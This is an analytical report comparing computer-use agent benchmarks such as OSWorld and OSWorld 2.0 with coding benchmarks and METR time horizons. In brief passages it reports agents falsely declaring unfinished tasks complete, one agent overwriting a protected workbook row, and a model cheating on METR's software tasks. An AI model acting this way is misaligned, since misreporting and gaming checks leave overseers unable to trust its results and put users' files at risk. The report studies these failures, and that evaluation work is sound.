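One of OSWorld's impossible tasks was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. Among the web benchmarks, WebArena often compares an agent's answer with stored text, and it failed one agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench uses the open web, where agents ran into broken search engines and tests designed to block bots. WorkArena checks records in ServiceNow, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts. The samples are small, but they suggest that computer work is easier to grade when it ends in a structured record, much as coding is when there are tests to run.

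If the OSWorld error rate applied to Fable 5's failures, correcting the errors would add about 2.5 points to its score. The true figure could be higher, because a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, so broken tasks account for a larger share of its failures. But Dong and colleagues did not review any passes, so they cannot say whether scores are too low overall. The lenient scripts that Epoch AI found would make scores too high.

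These errors also make further gains harder to interpret. Fable 5 failed about 50 of the 361 tasks. If around 36 tasks still have serious errors, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, those errors could have caused many of the failures. An agent that went from 86% to 95% might only have become better at guessing what a faulty script will accept.

### Clicking, typing code and taking too long

A high score does not prove that an agent worked through menus and buttons, because many of the tasks can be done partly or entirely with commands or code. Epoch AI counted about 15% of the benchmark's tasks as needing only a terminal, including one to force-quit a frozen program. In a further 30%, code can replace much of the clicking. One of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python.

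An agent restricted to the mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal window and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. Fable 5's score of 86.0% therefore measures what the model can do with a mouse and keyboard, but not how often it used ordinary menus.

Even so, code cannot account for the whole score. If Fable 5 had used only code to pass every task in those two groups, which make up 45% of the benchmark, it would still have had to pass about three-quarters of the remaining tasks to reach 86%. Those tasks need more substantial use of the graphical interface. Some of the passes may be undeserved, but no agent could come close to that result in 2024.

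OSWorld's scores also don't account for speed. *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study, timed agents on these tasks. Two graduate students worked out the shortest sequence of actions a person would need for each of the 369 tasks, and the leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers thought should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the model a longer history with each step.

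The researchers also proposed a score that gives less credit for slow successes. A task done in twice the necessary number of steps counts as half a success. Agent S2, running Google's Gemini 2.5, scored 41.4% on the ordinary measure but 28.2% on this one, and only 17.4% when compared with a person who performs several actions before looking at the screen again. These agents are now old, and newer harnesses let a model send actions in groups. But the ordinary OSWorld score would still count a 30-second job that took an agent 12 minutes as a success, even though a user would have little reason to delegate it.

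### How far 86% carries

OSWorld tasks are realistic but small. Epoch AI describes most of them, such as adding page numbers to a document, as part of a larger activity. The median task needs six actions, and only 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104. The files are often already open when the agent starts, so someone else has decided what needs doing and found the material.

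A small model can do well on such tasks. In April 2026, XLANG Lab verified a score of 80.4% for Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that H Company trained specifically to operate computers. Claude Opus 5, a much more general system, scored only three points higher. Since a small specialist can come this close, the tasks probably require little beyond accurate pointer control and familiarity with ordinary programs. Agents now have both, at least for jobs that take a person a few minutes in common software.

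Inferring anything about arbitrary tasks is much harder. XLANG Lab acknowledged in 2025 that it had chosen commonly used software and mostly avoided tasks that take a long time, need deep professional expertise, involve understanding video or require quick reactions. An accountant's month-end closing would fall outside the benchmark because of its length and the expertise it needs. In June 2026 the lab released *OSWORLD 2.0* to test much longer workflows.

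## Long workflows: strict completion against partial credit

Each of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 is a whole piece of work, such as filing a travel claim or rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. The best agent in June 2026 met every requirement in about a fifth of them, and later models have done so in roughly two-fifths. Agents also do a large part of the work on many tasks they fail, so their scores depend heavily on whether unfinished work earns credit.

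### How the lab built and scored the tasks

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. They usually had to learn the field first, from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and the software itself. They took ideas from Reddit discussions, online guides and their own jobs. The lab also interviewed professionals, but that was too expensive to do at scale. The tasks therefore mostly reflect how well-informed outsiders understand professional work.

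The agent works on an Ubuntu desktop whose programs include a video editor, engineering design software and a music notation editor. It also uses some of the 31 websites that the lab hosts, such as MailHub in place of Gmail and VaultBank in place of an online bank. Hosting the sites avoids the redesigns and bot blocks that spoiled some tasks in the first OSWorld. About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or services.

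In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In six tasks, including at least one of those ten, the agent must ask a simulated user about something missing or wrong. A language model plays this user and answers only from facts the lab supplied for that task.

At the end of a run, a script checks the files and websites against a list of weighted checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. The agent can meet them in any order. The partial score is the average share of the total checkpoint weight that an agent earns, while strict completion requires every checkpoint. Epoch AI charts only strict completion. If a checkpoint requires judgment, such as whether an email suits its context, a language model answers a yes-or-no question about it. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score.

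The human times are approximate. Two annotators each estimated a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints to get its median of about 1.6 hours. Two people also worked through each task to check that it could be done. But the lab published no human success rate, so OSWorld 2.0 has no human baseline like the 72% on the first benchmark.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

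One task shows why so much can go wrong. The user wants the agent to claim expenses for attending NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and for giving a talk at Stanford. According to the instruction, the receipts should be in the inbox, the agent can confirm the charges in the bank account, and an earlier claim has the user's personal details. The expense policy is already open in a word processor.

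The agent starts by scrolling through the policy. By step 9 it has found the account codes it will need for the form, 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance. It then opens the inbox, which contains the conference registration, flight tickets and two Airbnb receipts. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service, $247.38 for taxes and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick the total and still have it right when it fills in the form much later.

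At step 139 the agent opens the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank account for travel and matches two flights and two stays to the emails. It then writes and runs a short Python program that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. It spends most of the remaining steps on the expense form, entering five expenses, attaching the documents and choosing an approver. The task also includes an email that can arrive partway through and change the claim, and an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

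The agent submitted the claim at step 492 and scored 0.76. It gave the wrong location for a daily allowance and left out a few of the images. The run counts as a failure under strict completion. A finance office might well send the claim back, though correcting it would take the user much less time than starting again.

### The first results

The table gives the main results from June, with up to 500 steps per task. The first three models could send several actions in one step, while the other two sent one at a time. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the strict completion rate.

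| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $50 |

MiniMax M3 cost the least per completed task, but it completed about one in 22 attempts, and a user would have to check them to find the good one. Checking them all would soon cost more than running the model.

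Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial-credit score was only five points higher, but it completed over 50% more tasks, so its main advantage was finishing work that both models could start.

Allowing an agent more steps raised its partial score more than its strict completion rate. Snorkel AI, the lab's research and data partner, publishes a leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0* with results at several step limits. When Opus 4.7 took one action at a time, raising its limit from 300 steps to 500 increased its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%. Its strict completion rate rose from 13.0% to 13.9%, a gain of one task.

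Longer tasks were harder, as the lab's breakdown by human time shows.

| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

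The groups are small, so a model that fails all 17 of the longest tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 16%. But the drop above two hours is large and appears for both of the stronger models.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed at least three-quarters of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and they did only slightly worse on tasks of about two hours. If GPT-5.5 had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its 24.0% completion rate on the shortest tasks would imply less than 3% on the 90-to-137-minute group. It completed 16.7%, so something other than length must explain many of the failures.

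Part of the explanation is that some tasks are easy for people but hard for agents. XLANG Lab called a task easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 0.7. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour met this standard. In one hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

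### Where the runs went wrong

XLANG Lab concluded that agents could handle individual clicks and pieces of code but lost track of the task as a whole. The agents dropped conditions in the instruction, overlooked new information and guessed when they should have asked.

In one task, a manager posts budget rules and approved suppliers in a team chat, and the agent must record the right purchases in a workbook. During the run, one message makes an exception for a single item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed an approval that came late. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

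In another task, a visa application requires proof of $18,000 in funds, but the certificate on file shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and then submitted the application. It still lost marks because the scoring script compared answers incorrectly.

Some failures came from a lack of specialist skill. One agent spent 202 steps rebuilding a support bracket from an engineering drawing, mostly by writing code for the design program, and scored 0.35. Agents attempting this task typically produced a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

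The lab had GPT-5.5 label the problems in four models' runs to measure how common each one was, and people checked the labels. A run could have several labels. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared the task finished in 83% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one of its 108 runs, so it could nearly always have checked its work further. This fits the lab's finding that every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair.

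Two other labels complicate the lab's conclusion. Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or hitting things on the screen in 46% of its runs, and Sonnet 4.6 did in 53%. The figure was 20% for GPT-5.5, which worked mainly through code. These errors may not have caused the final failures, but they suggest that the models that relied most on the screen still struggled with basic control of it.

The labels also suggest that the benchmark has faults. In about 40% of the runs by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, a mismatch between what the agent had visibly done and what the environment or script recorded may have contributed to the failure. If even a small share of these mismatches kept an agent from passing its last checkpoint, the strict scores from June were too low.

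The evidence on whether agents struggle with messages that arrive mid-task is also mixed. XLANG Lab lists this among the agents' main weaknesses, and their partial scores on the ten tasks with such messages were slightly below average. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each fully completed three of the ten, about twice their usual rate. Ten tasks are too few to show whether the weakness is real.

### Scores since June

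Scores have risen quickly, but developers have reported them under different conditions. The table combines results from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 with others that Steel.dev has collected.

| Agent | Strict | Partial | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic; August release with further fixes, average of five runs |
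| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular; $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI; August release, only tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 69.2% | Google; same offline tasks, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta; August release, its own harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |

The order of these rows is not a reliable ranking, because results depend heavily on the conditions. Claude Opus 5, for example, has at least five results.

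| Claude Opus 5 result | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Anthropic, August release with further fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Anthropic, earlier system card | not listed | 70.6% |
| XLANG Lab, offline tasks | not listed | 70.2% |
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% |

This one model's scores vary by 13 points on strict completion and 9 on the partial score, more than the gap between most of the rival models in the previous table.

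One cause is that the tasks keep changing. XLANG Lab numbers its releases and warns against comparing results across them. Its own June results come from the 24 June release, while most later results use the 8 August release. Anthropic then added corrections to task setup and grading that it had reported to the lab. It says the results with these corrections replace the earlier ones for Opus 5 and are not directly comparable with them. OpenAI left out the tasks that need internet access and used the lab's official settings for Claude.

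Another cause is the model that grades the judgment checkpoints. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. When the lab tested four possible judges on 20 tasks, they agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints, and some were stricter than the people. Even small differences matter for strict completion. If a task has three judged checkpoints, which is about average if all checkpoints carry equal weight, a judge that is right on 98.5% of checkpoints would pass 96% of perfect runs, while one that is right on 93% would pass only 80%.

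Safeguards can also lower a score. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its normal misuse safeguards on and gave it zero on any task where they intervened. The resulting score fairly reflects what a customer would get, but it probably understates what the model can do.

None of this fully explains the difference between the two entries for Opus 5 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Both list maximum effort and several actions per step, and the page gives no reason for the difference. Neither percentage is possible for a single run of 108 tasks, but the higher one matches 43 completed tasks out of 97, and the lower one matches 33 out of 105. Some tasks may therefore have had no score and been left out of the calculation, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. Counting the missing tasks as failures would give 39.8% and 30.6%. The higher figure would then be almost the same as Anthropic's,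 but the two entries would still differ by nine points.

Comparisons under the same conditions are more trustworthy. In Anthropic's tests, strict completion rose from 36.1% for Fable 5 to 39.6% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's tests, the partial score rose from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Differences in conditions also can't fully explain the progress since June, because even the lower of Snorkel AI's two strict results for Opus 5 at maximum effort is about 1.5 times the best result in June.

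Agents have become faster and cheaper too. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours, although OpenAI's figure excludes tasks that need the internet. Simular reported a cost of $15.70 per task, which works out to about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of the figure for Opus 4.8 in June. Simular helped create the benchmark and tested its own agent.

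Steel.dev lists no results for the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra), so the best agents today may score higher than any of these figures.

### How much an unfinished task is worth

Agents now earn more partial credit on the tasks they fail, although the gap between partial and strict scores has barely grown, from 34 points for Opus 4.8 in June to 36 for Fable 5.1. Completed tasks earn full credit, so the average credit on failed tasks is (P − S)/(1 − S), where P is the partial score and S is the strict score. This average rose from 43% for Opus 4.8 to 62% for Fable 5.1. Some of the rise may come from corrections to the benchmark, but the average also rose under Anthropic's fixed conditions, from 58% for Fable 5 to 62% for Fable 5.1.

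Errors are also concentrated in some tasks. If Fable 5.1 had an independent 77.9% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them about once in a thousand attempts. It actually completes 41.7% of tasks, because it gets some entirely right and makes many errors on others. The GPT-5 agent showed a similar pattern across repeated runs of the original OSWorld.

A partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. Simular's agent and Fable 5 both scored about 73% on the partial measure, but Fable 5 completed 36.1% of tasks and Simular's agent 28.25%. Conditions differed between those tests, but the two measures also diverged for Opus 5 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. At a higher effort setting, its partial score rose from 64.9% to 73.1%, while its completion rate rose only from 33.0% to 33.3%.

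Both measures can misrepresent the value of the work. Under partial credit, an agent can earn most of the credit for a claim even if it gets the amount wrong, which makes the claim useless. Strict completion gives the same score for a missing screenshot as for a missing claim. The strict score also depends on how many checkpoints the task's author includes, since each one is another chance to fail.

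The gap between partial credit and strict completion can be wide when a task has many requirements. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The agent receives a set of documents and a short request like one a partner would give an associate, and a language model checks the result against a list of criteria, with a median of 56 per task. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 19.09% of tasks.

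The agent in that test used a command line and a Python tool, with no graphical interface, so difficulty with such interfaces can't be the general reason agents do most of a long job correctly but fail to finish it. The same models would probably leave long workflows on OSWorld 2.0 incomplete even if they operated the interface without error.

Neither score measures how long a person would need to find and correct the agent's mistakes, which is what an employer would most want to know. Two wrong fields in an expense claim might take five minutes to fix if the agent points them out, and much longer if someone has to check all five expenses against the receipts. Such full checks are probably common, since agents often declare unfinished work complete.

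### Other tests of long work

Agents' Last Exam also consists of long professional tasks, but it lets agents use any tools, including code and direct requests to services. XLANG Lab notes that only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 4. Even with a free choice of tools, the best agents fail about half of these tasks.

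OpenAI earlier reported scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.5% for Opus 5. GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to be 12 points worse than the model it followed, so the earlier and later results probably come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules.

More specialized office work can be even harder. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate on Snorkel AI's site is 15.8%, for GPT-6 Astra working through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The same model scored 7.9% through ChatGPT, so the choice of product doubled its pass rate.

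Coding agents also often score low on long tasks. Snorkel AI lists a best result of 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files, and 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which uses work at the level of a senior engineer. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, the best agent reaches 71.2%. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current agents fail, and they replace tests that agents have mastered. A strict score of about 40% on OSWorld 2.0 falls within the range of these coding scores, so it doesn't by itself show that computer use is behind coding.

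## Coding and computer use compared in human working time

Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because each benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR has used this measure mainly for software work, but in 2025 it also made a rough comparison with computer use.

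### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and one of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

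METR first paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and timed their attempts. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. If a task had a continuous score, a run counted as a success when it reached a threshold that represented human performance.

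Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match each agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

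Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, or about 1.8 at the average β of roughly 0.6 that METR found. At that rate, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. This fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

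The result also depends on whose time METR counts. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' performance fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

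In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran few new experiments. It combined published AI scores with whatever information it could find on human times. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself.

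Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's central figure was about 50 times shorter, which gives a computer-use horizon of about two minutes if the software horizon was 100 minutes. The computer-use horizon was growing at a similar rate to the others, though, and METR estimated that it was about two years behind them. Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

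The computer-use estimate was among the weakest in the study. For OSWorld, METR had only each agent's overall score, which was not enough to work out both h and β. It therefore assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon h at which the curve's average prediction across the tasks equaled the agent's actual score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

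The shortcut works best when an agent scores close to 50%. Suppose every task takes two minutes and an agent passes 86% of them. If we assume a slope β of 0.6, its horizon is about 16 minutes. If the true β is 1.0, the horizon is seven minutes, and if it is 0.3, the horizon is more than two hours. The best OSWorld scores in early 2025 were around 40%, so a wrong slope mattered much less then than it would now.

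METR also treated human failures differently for OSWorld and its own software tasks. It divided the OSWorld times by 0.7236, the share of tasks people had passed, to allow for the extra difficulty of tasks that people often fail. It didn't adjust the software times this way, because many of the human failures there had causes that don't apply to AI, such as lack of effort. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise the software horizons by 28% to 47%. Adjusting the software times too would therefore have widened the 2025 gap somewhat.

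METR suspected that poor tooling explained part of the gap. The original OSWorld paper reported inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. o3's score later jumped when a second model located its click targets, which supports this explanation. But agents on WebArena were also far behind, even though they could read the page's underlying code, so inaccurate clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

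### Software horizons since then

All of those figures describe models from early 2025. Software horizons have since become much longer, and METR has had trouble measuring them. The table combines METR's own figures with those reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

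| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% horizon on software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week |

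METR began to run out of hard tasks in early 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks in its larger set take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. Many of the human times are also estimates. In January, METR (2026) announced that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

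The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same runs. The model cheated on some tasks, and its horizon depends on whether METR counts those runs as failures, excludes them or counts them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. But the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

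Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. The update included longer tasks, and they wrote that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Faisal, citing a report by The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra's horizon as about a working week and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that models still did worse than people on open-ended work that needs judgment.

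These horizons apply to self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that they greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A working week is therefore a poor guide to how much a programmer can safely delegate. But METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in other fields too, so this doesn't show that computer use is any closer to coding.

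### A rough horizon for computer use in 2026

METR's page on time horizons still relies on the 2025 study for fields other than software, so a newer comparison has to use the two versions of OSWorld. In June 2026, leading models passed around 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, which take people a median of about two minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed fewer than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Their 50% horizons were therefore probably between two and 45 minutes.

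Scores from one model on both benchmarks can narrow the range, because two results are enough to solve for the logistic curve's two unknowns, h and β. The calculation below assumes that every task takes the median time for its benchmark, which is two minutes for the original OSWorld and 96 minutes for OSWorld 2.0.

| Model | Original OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0, strict | Implied β | Implied 50% horizon |
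|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 0.53 | about 17 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 36.1% | 0.43 | about 38 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 39.6% | 0.36 | about 43 minutes |

The slope for Opus 4.8 is close to METR's usual 0.6, which is mildly reassuring. The other two models were tested on a later version of OSWorld 2.0 with corrected tasks and grading, which may explain part of their longer horizons. The estimate could be checked against a breakdown by task length, but nobody has published one for these newer models.

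On these figures, the best software horizon is about 60 times the computer-use horizon (40 hours compared with 40 minutes). METR's central estimate of this ratio in 2025 was about 50. Computer-use agents have improved a lot since then, but coding agents seem to have improved by about the same factor. The true ratio could plausibly be 20 or 200. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move the software horizons alone by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the computer-use figure is even less certain.

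The gap looks smaller in calendar time. If the time horizon of coding agents doubled every four to seven months before reaching o3's 110 minutes, it passed 40 minutes in the second half of 2024. By this measure, computer-use agents have roughly caught up with the coding assistants of late 2024, the fixed reference point some people have in mind. They are still about two years behind current coding agents, the same lag METR judged them to have in 2025.

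### Why human time is an imperfect common unit

Strict scoring probably makes computer use look worse than it is. An agent must pass an average of 27 checkpoints to complete an OSWorld 2.0 task, but only a single automatic scorer to complete one of METR's software tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their software work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Grading software tasks as strictly as computer use would probably shorten agents' time horizon on software and narrow the gap.

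The two OSWorld benchmarks also differ in subject matter. OSWorld 2.0, which has the longer tasks, includes engineering design, video editing and visa applications, so an agent may fail a task because it lacks specialist knowledge and would fail a shorter version too. Within OSWorld 2.0, task length had little effect on GPT-5.5's success up to about two hours. If typical tasks in the under-45-minute and 90-to-137-minute groups take 30 and 110 minutes, GPT-5.5's β is about 0.24. METR dropped benchmarks from its main analysis when most models had a β below 0.25, because a time horizon means little if longer tasks are hardly harder. However, these groups are small, and the difference between them is based on six completed tasks in one and four in the other.

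The time a task takes a person may be a worse guide to its difficulty for an agent in computer use than in coding. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows on desktop computers and phones, explains that people cope easily with pop-ups and small layout changes but can be slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but they have trouble with crowded layouts and with confirming that a file has been saved. METR would count entering a thousand separate receipts as one short task done a thousand times, however long it took a person. *OSWORLD 2.0* likewise avoided making tasks long through repetition, and it concluded that time-horizon trends carry over "only partially" to computer use.

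Even on METR's own tasks, the ratio between two time horizons can be misleading. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on its 228 software tasks. They estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from the data, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

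Most of the 2025 gap fell within this flat stretch. Going from two minutes to 100 takes 5.6 doublings, 3.9 of which lie between two and 30 minutes. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, computer-use agents in 2025 were closer to coding agents than a ratio of 50 suggests, and their recent progress from two minutes to about 40 would have been the easier part. Nobody has tested this yet, which would require success rates and human working times for individual tasks.

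Time horizons also don't measure how long the agent takes. METR says that coding agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write the code in one go. But *OSExpert* (2026) found that computer-use agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on professional software. Those were older agents, though, and in OpenAI's simulations GPT-6 Astra takes less than half the median human time on OSWorld 2.0.

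### One model on both kinds of test

Another way to compare the two skills is to look at one model's scores on coding and computer-use benchmarks. OpenAI published both for GPT-6 Astra, along with results for other models.

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | coding | 57.9% | 37.3% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
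| DeepSWE v1.1 | coding | 74.1% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | coding | 53.3% | 47.5% | 53.4% | 43.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | computer use | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | not listed |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | computer use | 92.7% | 76.9% | not listed | not listed |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | not listed |

GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on OSWorld 2.0 as on DeepSWE, and well above its result on Terminal-Bench. But its OSWorld figure includes credit for partly completed tasks, while Terminal-Bench counts a task only if the finished work passes its tests. Other agents with similar partial scores on OSWorld fully completed only 28% to 36% of the tasks, so these percentages don't show that the model is at least as good at computer use as at coding.

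GPT-6 Astra's 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro is even less comparable. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the right control in a screenshot of professional software, which is one small part of using a computer. The score suggests that finding controls is no longer the model's main obstacle, but it doesn't show that the model can finish a job in those programs.

Results also differ between coding tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but only a third as high on Terminal-Bench. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose by 1.4 points on DeepSWE, 6.9 on OSWorld 2.0 and 20.6 on Terminal-Bench. A percentage point therefore represents a much larger improvement on some tests than on others, and the apparent gap between coding and computer use depends on which tests are chosen.

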